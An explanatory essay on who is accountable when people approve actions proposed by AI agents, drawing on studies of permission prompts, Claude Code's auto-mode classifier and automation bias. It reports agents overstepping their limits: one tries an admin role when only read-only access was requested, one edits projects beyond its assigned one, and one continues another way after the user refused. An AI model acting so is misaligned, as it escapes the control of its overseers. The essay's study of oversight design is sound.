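# Who is accountable when a user approves an action proposed by AI

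## What it means to author an action that software proposed

Many AI products propose an action, such as running a command or sending a message, and wait for a person to approve it. The record of that approval usually shows who clicked and when, but it does not show what that person understood. If the action causes harm, people often disagree about whose action it was and who should answer for it. The author of an action is the person or organisation whose judgement it expresses and who can justify it when asked. When software proposes an action and a person clicks to approve it, it can be hard to identify an author.

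Suppose a manager at a firm that services gas boilers tells an office worker to clear out old customer records. The worker passes the task to an AI agent, a system that carries out steps on its own once instructed. The agent searches the customer database and proposes to delete 4,300 records. The screen shows that number, the words "inactive customers" and an Approve button. The worker glances at it, finds the number plausible and clicks. The agent had treated anyone without an invoice in three years as inactive, but 600 of these customers had paid for long service plans in advance, so the firm never sent them invoices. The deletion removes their records, including the dates of their annual safety checks.

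Five parties are involved. The developer is the company that built the AI model. The designer decided what the product would propose, what the screen would show and when the agent would stop for approval. In this case, the designer chose to show a count and leave out the three-year rule. The developer and designer are often the same company. The deployer is the boiler firm, which uses the product in its work. The user is the office worker, who instructs the system and approves its proposals. An affected person bears the result without having approved anything, such as a customer whose boiler goes unchecked that winter.

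The word "responsible" can mean that someone caused the deletion, authorised it, understood it or bore its consequences, and here the answers differ. The agent's command removed the records, but the designer's choice of screen and the worker's click were also causes. Only the worker authorised the deletion. Nobody understood it, because the worker knew that the firm sold prepaid plans but never saw the rule, and the designer could have shown her the rule but knew nothing about the plans. As for the consequences, the firm loses business, the customers go without a service they bought, and the worker may lose her job. A court might also hold the firm liable and order it to compensate the customers. Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm, and it can fall on a party that did not author the action.

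A clerk who went through the files by hand would have caused and authorised each deletion, and would have looked at what she was deleting. An approval screen makes it easy to authorise deletions without looking at the files. The problem is older than AI. Farrag and Saber (2026) point out in *Where Accountability Lives*, a preprint on coding agents, that an approval on a software change never recorded what the reviewer understood, even when humans wrote all the code.

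### What accountability requires

Accountability has a narrower meaning than responsibility. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance, Bovens defined it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a court or a professional body. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

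Scholars had disputed whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens kept them because the possibility of a sanction, even if never imposed, distinguishes giving an account from just passing on information. He preferred the broader word "consequences" to "sanctions" because a forum may also reward good conduct, and an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still secure redress.

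On this definition, the boiler firm's activity log doesn't make anyone accountable. Bovens treats that kind of transparency as a precondition for accountability, useful to a forum that has questions to ask. The worker's forum is her manager, who can question and dismiss her. She can explain what she did but can hardly justify it, because the reasons for picking those 4,300 records were not hers. The designer might be able to justify the sparse screen, but neither the worker nor the customers can easily make the designer do so.

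The agent cannot answer for an action in the worker's place. In *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a March 2026 opinion article in Undark, the neurocritical care physician and bioethicist Adam Schiavi argues that an agent can generate reasons and simulate regret but cannot bear a sanction or repair the damage. He calls it "responsibility laundering" when people point to the bot to avoid answering themselves. He proposes a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorises the agent's limits and remains answerable even if it exceeds them. This would give every forum someone to question, but it would not ensure that the named person knew what the agent was about to do.

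### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the common view that a person can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose between alternatives. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who meets this condition. It describes how the machine will behave, which transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is then responsible for the result unless the machine departs from its specified behavior, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

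Matthias argued that machines which learn during use break this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and someone loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted the failure, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Nobody in the building controlled those settings. A responsibility gap is a harm like this one, for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility.

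Matthias considered and rejected something close to an approval screen as a way to close the gap. In a footnote on software that diagnoses lung cancer, he called it the "trivial solution" to have a human expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. But the software was meant for places without experts, and if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. Today's approval products do supply a human for every proposal, sometimes an expert such as a doctor or lawyer, and sometimes an office worker with other things to do. Matthias also observed that supervision becomes impossible when the machine has an informational advantage over its operator. The boiler firm's agent had this advantage because it had processed the whole database, while the worker had read one line.

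Somebody usually gets blamed anyway. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over what the system did. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

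One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they believed too much water was flowing. But a relief valve had jammed open and was draining the cooling water. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Newspapers reported human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, yet its report still contrasted failing humans with equipment that was good enough.

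Nobody fits the blame in Matthias's lift example, whereas several people did at Three Mile Island, and the public blamed the wrong ones, or at least too few of them. When there is a true gap, society needs a way to cover losses that are no one's fault, and Matthias mentions taxation and insurance as existing ways to do so. A crumple zone instead calls for someone to look into decisions made earlier and higher up. The deleted records look more like a crumple zone. The office worker's name is the one in the log, but somebody chose to leave the rule off the screen, and somebody at the firm let her remove thousands of records with one click.

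### Control without judgement

Treating her as a second Three Mile Island operator is difficult because she had complete power to stop the deletion, and nothing on the screen misled her about how to use it. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) deals with people in her position. The essay is an argument by one author, Luke Walton, who founded a company that builds AI systems for small businesses and discloses that AI models helped him draft it. No journal has reviewed it.

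Walton's main example is a recruiter who works from a ranked list of applicants. She can overrule the ranking, but the software ranks people by how likely they are to be a "high performer", and no one at the firm, including her, has decided what that should mean for the job. Walton says that such a decision has no author. He distinguishes an attributive gap, where no human is close enough to the outcome to answer for it, from an answerability gap, where many people are close enough but none of them judged the terms on which the decision rested. Schiavi's human-of-record would close the attributive gap but could leave the answerability gap open.

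Walton holds that authorship takes judgement at five points: what the system is for, what standard its outputs must meet, how to verify them, whether to accept a given output, and whether to stand behind the final form. One person can settle the purpose and the standard in advance for thousands of decisions, and may work far from the person who clicks. The other three judgements must be made each time. A doctor who uses software to draft a clinical note can meet all five requirements at normal working speed. Her profession set the standards and she adopted them, she corrects the draft against what happened in the room, and she signs it. At the boiler firm, the only hard part of the task was deciding what "old" should mean. Nobody ever decided that it should mean three years without an invoice, yet that definition was already in place when the Approve button appeared.

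Walton also denies that a correct result makes the person who approves it its author. In his example, software ranks customer-support tickets by urgency, using a definition no one disputes, and an operator accepts the ranking. Although the ranking is correct, the operator has not judged anything.

Several philosophers doubt that any of this amounts to a gap. As Walton reports their views, Tigard thinks existing practices of blame can extend to new technology, Königs finds the gap underspecified and its harms overstated, and Kiener argues that harms involving AI usually offer too many responsible parties. Walton replies that one can find one or many parties to blame without finding anyone who exercised judgement. That seems correct, but it will not persuade a reader who cares only about results and sees no reason to second-guess a list of tickets in the right order. Walton's more practical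 argument for that reader is that a good record makes it reasonable to stop checking, so people are no longer paying attention when an exceptional case arrives that looks like the others. The essay offers no measurements to support this prediction about behaviour, but some now exist for people who approve coding agents' commands.

### Why credit and blame can come apart

If all 4,300 records had been dead, the manager would have thanked the worker for tidying the database with the same click. People readily credit whoever was nearest when things went well, but to assign blame they have to settle the harder question of who can answer for the action.

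Software can now do writing that would earn a person a byline, so medical publishers have had to decide whether it can be an author. Longwoods' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, which adapts recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), rules out naming an AI tool as an author because a tool cannot answer for whether the work is accurate, honest and original. Under the policy, humans are responsible for whatever they submit, including the parts that software helped to produce. For large research groups, ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* states that everyone named as an author should meet several conditions, including approving the final manuscript and being able to take public responsibility for it.

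The law could also assign credit and blame to different people or companies. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that human and machine contributions to a piece of work are often impossible to separate. They would give copyright to the person who directed the work. For harms, they would stop asking who caused what and either hold enterprises strictly liable, which requires no proof of fault, or use no-fault compensation schemes. A user could then own what the system produced without having to pay for the damage it did.

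### The claim and its rival

The central claim is that in high-stakes products, what the approver understands and who bears the consequences matter more than accuracy. High-stakes products are those in which a mistake is serious and hard to reverse, and accuracy is the share of a system's proposals that are correct.

Part of this argument is about fairness. A success rate cannot settle who should answer for a particular failure. Matthias pointed out that knowing 97 per cent of his lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance does not guarantee against errors, and is no useful answer to someone who asks about responsibility. It is hard to see how a better statistic would help. The other part is the empirical claim that, in real products, helping approvers understand more and placing losses on whoever could have prevented them would reduce serious harm more than a further gain in accuracy.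 This could turn out to be false, or it may hold for one product and fail for another.

A rival view holds that the question is unimportant if the system is accurate enough. Few people who ride in lifts understand the controls, but this rarely bothers them because lifts work and insurance can deal with the exceptions. On this view, an attentive approver is a stopgap for mediocre software, and a company would do better to improve the model.

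The boiler firm's case gives the rival view some support. If each record counts as a separate proposal, the agent was right about 86 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it would have deleted 43 live customers instead of 600, and that improvement would have mattered more to the other 557 than the question of who authored the decision. But the worker would have understood no more than she did. The remaining 43 would still have lost their safety checks through a decision that nobody made, and the firm might have taken longer to notice because there would have been so few complaints. Much depends on whether accuracy rises faster than checking declines, which has to be determined by calculation and experiment.

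A reader can test the claim against any real case by asking what the approver understood, who bore the loss, and whether a more accurate model would have changed either answer.

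## Approving commands in Claude Code

Claude Code is an agent for programmers made by Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it stopped by default before running a command or changing a file and showed a permission prompt, a short message that lets the user allow or refuse the step. The prompts are meant to keep users safe, but they require a lot of clicking. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this leads over time to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

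An approval prompt usually shows the command itself, which can be hard to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) reproduces a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. The prompt contained a line of code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error message if it did not, made the replacement and then searched the file for both words. One of the possible answers approved the command and also turned off future prompts for that kind of edit. A programmer can work out what the code does with some effort. Some short commands are harder to judge, because "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever is in the script, which the prompt doesn't show.

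Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision (some reports belong to both groups). People who post such reports have usually had something go wrong, so the collection cannot show how often users stop a bad command, which would take an experiment to measure.

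### The experiment with 1,053 testers

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an Anthropic product announcement dated 7 August 2026, describes a test of whether people approve dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command did not run.

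The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automated check, which stopped 937, or 89%. The check stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check had let through, so a tester and the check together would have stopped 943 and missed 110 dangerous commands.

The testers also got worse as a session went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change with session length. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, for instance by clicking faster.

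Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The vendor recorded testers' clicks but not what they understood, so the result does not distinguish those who never read the command from those who read it and missed the danger. Some testers may also have seen the danger and not minded, because the code was not theirs and they had nothing to lose. Programmers who risked losing their own work might check more carefully.

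Programmers claim to check requests more carefully when the stakes are higher. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

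In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than others. If that were true of Anthropic's testers, a clearly dangerous command should have stood out. Either people overestimate their own care or they are much more careful with their own code than with a stranger's, and neither study can show which. I think the 13.6% catch rate is better evidence about someone clicking through a long session of routine work than about a worried engineer looking at a live system.

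### Why users reject plans but approve commands

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is little evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97 in every 100 commands were harmless. It is worrying because of the experiment's results.

Users respond differently when Claude presents a plan of what it intends to do. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of these plans. This may be because a plan is written in ordinary language and deals with things users know about, such as what the program is for, so they can judge it. They often cannot judge a command, because it deals with file paths and options that the agent selected. The office worker at the boiler firm knew about the prepaid service plans, so she could have objected at once to a plan to delete every customer without an invoice in three years.

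But users may reject a perfectly safe plan because it leaves out a feature or because they have since thought of a better idea. Rejecting a plan is also easy before work begins, whereas refusing a command interrupts a half-finished job. And a plan contains more to disagree with than a command that lists the contents of a folder. Anthropic's usage data therefore can't show whether people catch dangers more often in plans than in command prompts. To compare the two fairly, an experimenter would have to plant the same dangerous step in both and count how many people stopped it.

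Many users now review few commands or none. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Salerno and colleagues warn against concluding that these users want the agent to act freely, because their interviewees also clicked "allow" out of habit or because a deadline was close. A product that treats past clicks as the user's settled wishes could make permanent an approval that the user gave only out of fatigue.

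### The automated check becomes the default

Anthropic calls the automated check auto mode. A separate AI classifier examines the agent's actions before they run and blocks those that appear irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After repeated blocks, the product returns to manual prompts. In one incident inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and the check blocked Claude's attempt to use a role with full administrative control over the account.

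Anthropic also compared the two methods in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file counted as 0, deleting rows from a live database as 7, and leaking a company's entire source code as 10. Harm rated 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

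The session data is weaker evidence than the experiment, partly because the sessions were not randomly assigned to one method or the other. Engineers working on live systems may have preferred to keep manual prompts, which would raise the harm in manual sessions even if the prompts worked well. The percentages cover only sessions that were already suspicious, and Anthropic does not give the number of sessions or compare the model's grades with human ones. The experiment and the session data still point in the same direction, and they have different weaknesses.

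Based on this evidence, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026. Users who had set a different default kept it, and auto mode was initially opt-in for large organisations. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Anthropic's published figures come only from Claude Code, so they don't measure how well the check, or a person, would do on work other than programming.

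The change supports the rival view that accuracy is what counts. A more accurate reviewer replaced a less accurate one, so fewer dangerous commands should get through. The approver's understanding did not improve, and in most cases there is no longer an approver.

The user also decides less of what happens. In Walton's terms, the user still decides what the task is for. But Anthropic wrote the default rules about which actions are too dangerous, an employer can add its own, and no person accepts or refuses most of the individual commands. How much the user has lost depends on how much judgement they used when they approved commands themselves. Someone who approved six dangerous commands out of seven used little judgement, so they lost little by no longer being asked.

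That chance still has value when the user has information the check lacks. A check of this kind might have stopped the boiler firm's agent because a mass deletion is destructive, but it would have had no information about the prepaid plans. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, Anthropic found that the check missed 17%. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the check had detected the danger but had wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. The user's approval is supposed to settle whether an action is authorised.

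Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which people reviewing commands themselves caught one in seven dangerous commands, unless "review" means more than answering prompts. The distinction appears in the earlier post, according to which auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already examines every action carefully. If a company's database is lost, its customers will bear much of the loss whether its engineers reviewed each command or used auto mode. Contracts can also make the user responsible for the agent's output, as the Amazon outage will show.

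### Approving a plan and reviewing the result

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and automated review that they could neither see nor control. When the researchers selected "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, it still created an email draft without asking. They concluded that such products can appear to give users control while reducing the control they actually have.

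Having users approve a plan instead of each command is one way to give them fewer and better decisions, but the agent may then depart from the plan. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. He could not tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. Checkpoints during the work might help. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, though this preference doesn't show that checkpoints help people spot errors.

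Zhong and colleagues have the user make the main decision after the agent has acted, and make that decision reversible. They built a filesystem, the part of a computer that stores and organises files, that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user has seen them. The user reviews a list of files added, altered, renamed or deleted, then keeps or discards the changes. This lets the user see what a command did instead of guessing what it will do. The user still has to approve access to sensitive files beforehand, because nobody can undo an agent's having read a password.

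In a test of the system on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it without help in 8. In the other 3, the damage looked to the agent like part of the job, but the system had held back the changes, so a user could still reject them. The test does not show that a tired user would. Someone who skims prompts may well skim a list of 200 changed files, although they would only have to check the list once.

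### Stating consequences instead of commands

Some harmful results come from steps that each look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Partway through, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later it asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the tool is permitted and the file name is unremarkable. The request breaks the user's instruction only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier, which an ordinary approval prompt does not show.

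To find out what would help, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. The first screen showed only a short description of the action, and the second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also included the user's original instruction and a full chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. It did not label the action as a violation, so participants still had to compare it with the instruction. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the instruction.

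| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Statement of consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

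Understanding and safety improved together, which is consistent with the report's central claim. Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the relevant facts. The further gain from organising those facts around the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. A range this wide is not surprising with only 20 people per screen.

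The consequence screen also didn't help with some of the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a link across several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the consequence screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to convey such a chain. They also warn that the user has to trust the summary as well. If it is wrong but worded confidently, the user may accept it as readily as they would have accepted the command.

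Even with the plainest screen, these volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The numbers are not directly comparable because the tasks and people differed, but one reason for the gap is probably that half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe and judging them was their only job. Anthropic's testers had other work to do and met one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to real work. Making 100 decisions a day would also take about 55 minutes with the consequence screen and 27 with the short description. That may be reasonable for a few serious actions, but few programmers would accept it for every command.

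### Rules set in advance

A person could also decide before the agent starts, at a quiet moment, by setting a rule such as "never delete anything" that then applies every time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

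One group approved or refused each action. In another, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The remaining participants set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 59.6% for those who had to approve each action and 53.9% for those with the AI reviewer. After adjustment, the rule-writers were 20.1 percentage points below the group that approved each action and 14.5 points below the group with the AI reviewer. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

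This was mostly because of the rules they chose. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which put the decision off until the agent was already working. Participants then approved most of what came up. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule brought up an overreach action that the participant had earlier said the agent should never take, and the participant approved it in 24 of those cases. Yet this group felt about as much in control as the others.

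Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". The people who chose "ask" did not know what was coming, and it must have seemed sensible to keep their options open. But they postponed the judgement that the rule was meant to record.

The AI reviewer referred ten actions to the participants, three that the tasks required and all seven that were overreach. Participants still approved 46.1% of the overreach. Claude Code's check partly avoids this outcome because it blocks an action first and involves the user only if the agent cannot find another way or asks for permission.

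Yan's study was limited to one scripted day, and no one could lose real money or data. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, although the original randomised sample gave similar results. The four categories may have been too broad, and people might commit more readily to a rule about a particular recipient or amount. Yan cannot tell why the rule-writers approved more overreach when asked, because they saw only the actions their own rules sent back to them.

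### What oversight asks of the companies

All these designs try to improve the moment of decision. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, argues against concentrating on that moment. It says that effective oversight requires users to know what the system can and cannot do, observe what it is doing, control how it works, and intervene in time when it fails. Companies tend to supply the means of intervention and sometimes control, partly because an approval button takes less work to build than a clear record of the agent's steps. Anthropic's testers could stop any command, but this did little good. A person cannot tell when to intervene without knowing what the system can do and seeing what it is doing.

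Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly's data to represent the whole group, when it should have worked out an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. By chance that fly was close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and was scored as correct. The researchers discovered the shortcut, which could give a wrong answer for other flies, only when they went through the agent's steps. Passi and Singh also expect reliable agents to make people complacent, an effect that an experiment with recruiters has measured.

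They conclude that users who must supervise without these conditions risk becoming moral crumple zones. They recommend that companies that build agents make it easier to trace a result back to the steps that produced it. They also recommend that organisations that deploy agents give the people who oversee them enough time, training and authority, and ensure that independent reviewers can access records after an incident. They base these recommendations on close observation of a laboratory and did not measure any reduction in harm, so how well the remedies work is still unknown. Giving overseers enough time may be the hardest, since organisations usually buy agents to save time.

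## Recruiters given more and less accurate AI advice

A more accurate system could lead to worse decisions if its reliability makes people complacent enough. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters. He hired them through an online freelance platform at their own hourly rates, about $40 on average, and gave each 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to decide whether to offer each applicant an interview, judging only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew which decisions were correct.

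Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One group worked without AI, and each of the others saw recommendations from a system that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. Their instructions included the system's accuracy. After 12 practice applications with feedback, each recruiter made 32 decisions without feedback. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The results cover 162 people, because he excluded 19 who failed an attention check.

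| Accuracy of the advice | How often recruiters followed it | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | n/a | 72.3% | 20.2 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 seconds |

(For the three groups with AI, the last two columns add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the average of the group without it.)

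Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system, and they followed its advice less often. They did not open noticeably more sections of each application, so they apparently spent the extra time thinking about the sections they did open.

The difference in correctness is much weaker, and at one percentage point it could easily be chance (p = 0.5). Dell'Acqua also combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence into a score from 1 to 10. The group with the worse system scored about 0.2 points higher, which is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). The experiment is therefore good evidence that people relax when they have better advice, but only weak evidence that they then decide worse. It may be more striking that making the advice ten points more accurate produced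 no visible improvement in the decisions.

Dell'Acqua explains this with an economic model in which a recruiter can either follow the machine or make an effort that guarantees the right answer. The recruiter would rather avoid effort, so makes it only when the machine's signal leaves enough doubt. A useless machine always leaves doubt, so the recruiter does all the work and gets everything right. With a perfect machine, the recruiter can get everything right without effort. Between these extremes, the recruiter sometimes relies on a machine that is wrong, and over part of that range a better machine leads to more mistakes because the recruiter's effort falls faster than the machine's errors do. Dell'Acqua assumed for simplicity that effort always leads to the right answer, but his recruiters were right only 72.3% of the time on their own, so extra effort could not have helped them nearly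 as much as it does in the model.

In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. He also notes that the groups read slightly different descriptions of the AI. Recruiters with the better system were told it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while those with the worse one were told it had performed "well" and made "some", so it is impossible to tell whether they reacted to those words or to the percentages.

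This was an early result, and *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, still cites the study as a 2022 working paper. The two imperfect systems were prediction algorithms that software engineers had written for a previous experiment. The institute, where Dell'Acqua works, suggests changing the interface rather than buying worse models. For example, firms could ask people to engage with a case before they see the recommendation.

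Recruiters might also accept a poor suggestion for reasons other than inattention. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), recruiters often said they would use AI even though it produced worse work than they could. They mostly cited efficiency or profit, and the risk of falling behind competitors. A warning to pay attention would not help these recruiters, because they had already noticed that the AI's work was worse.

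### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. For example, a recruiter who reads only the applications that software recommends will miss any good ones it did not recommend.

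*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale while seeing a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and made errors more often than a hospital would probably tolerate, so the figures are a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic.

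*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer to AI more when they would find it hard to confirm an answer independently. It also reports that explanations from the system do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice.

Recent work on agents has found similar problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) introduced a display that spelled out what a task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their answers were not meaningfully more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

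None of these studies varied the system's accuracy, so they do not repeat Dell'Acqua's test. They do suggest that reviewers often catch few of the system's errors, and the share they catch greatly affects whether better accuracy helps.

### When better accuracy reduces the loss

For a product that proposes actions to a reviewer, a simple formula combines accuracy and checking:

**Expected loss per action = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − catch rate) × cost of an uncaught error**

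The first term is the share of proposals that are wrong, and the second is the share of those wrong proposals that the reviewer approves. The table below is illustrative and uses an assumed cost of $10,000 per uncaught error.

| Accuracy | Catch rate | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60% | $80 |
| 99% | 20% | $80 |
| 99% | 10% | $90 |
| 98% | 5% | $190 |
| 99% | 0% | $100 |

Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the errors. But if reviewers then catch only 20% of errors instead of 60%, the share they miss doubles from 40% to 80%, and the expected loss stays at $80. If they catch only 10%, the expected loss is higher than with the old system.

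The last two rows show the opposite case. A reviewer who catches 5% of errors has almost no vigilance to lose, so the expected loss drops from $190 to $100 even if the improvement makes this person stop checking altogether.

Halving the AI's errors can increase the loss only if reviewers initially catch more than half of them. The share of errors that gets past reviewers would have to more than double, which is impossible if it starts at half or more. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6%, so if errors halved and the testers stopped checking entirely, the loss would still fall by 42%. All three groups of radiologists also caught less than half, if a correct final rating counts as a catch. For products with reviewers like these, the formula supports the rival view that a company should simply improve the model.

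The consequence screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment cut approvals of unsafe requests from 55.0% to 24.2%. If the AI's accuracy stayed the same, that would reduce the expected loss by 56%, slightly more than halving the AI's errors would. But reviewers would then catch more than half of unsafe requests, so a drop in vigilance could cancel the benefit of a later halving of the errors. This would happen if their catch rate fell from 76% to 52%.

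Human review will probably become somewhat less reliable as AI becomes more accurate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets, and errors become rarer as accuracy rises. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI improves.

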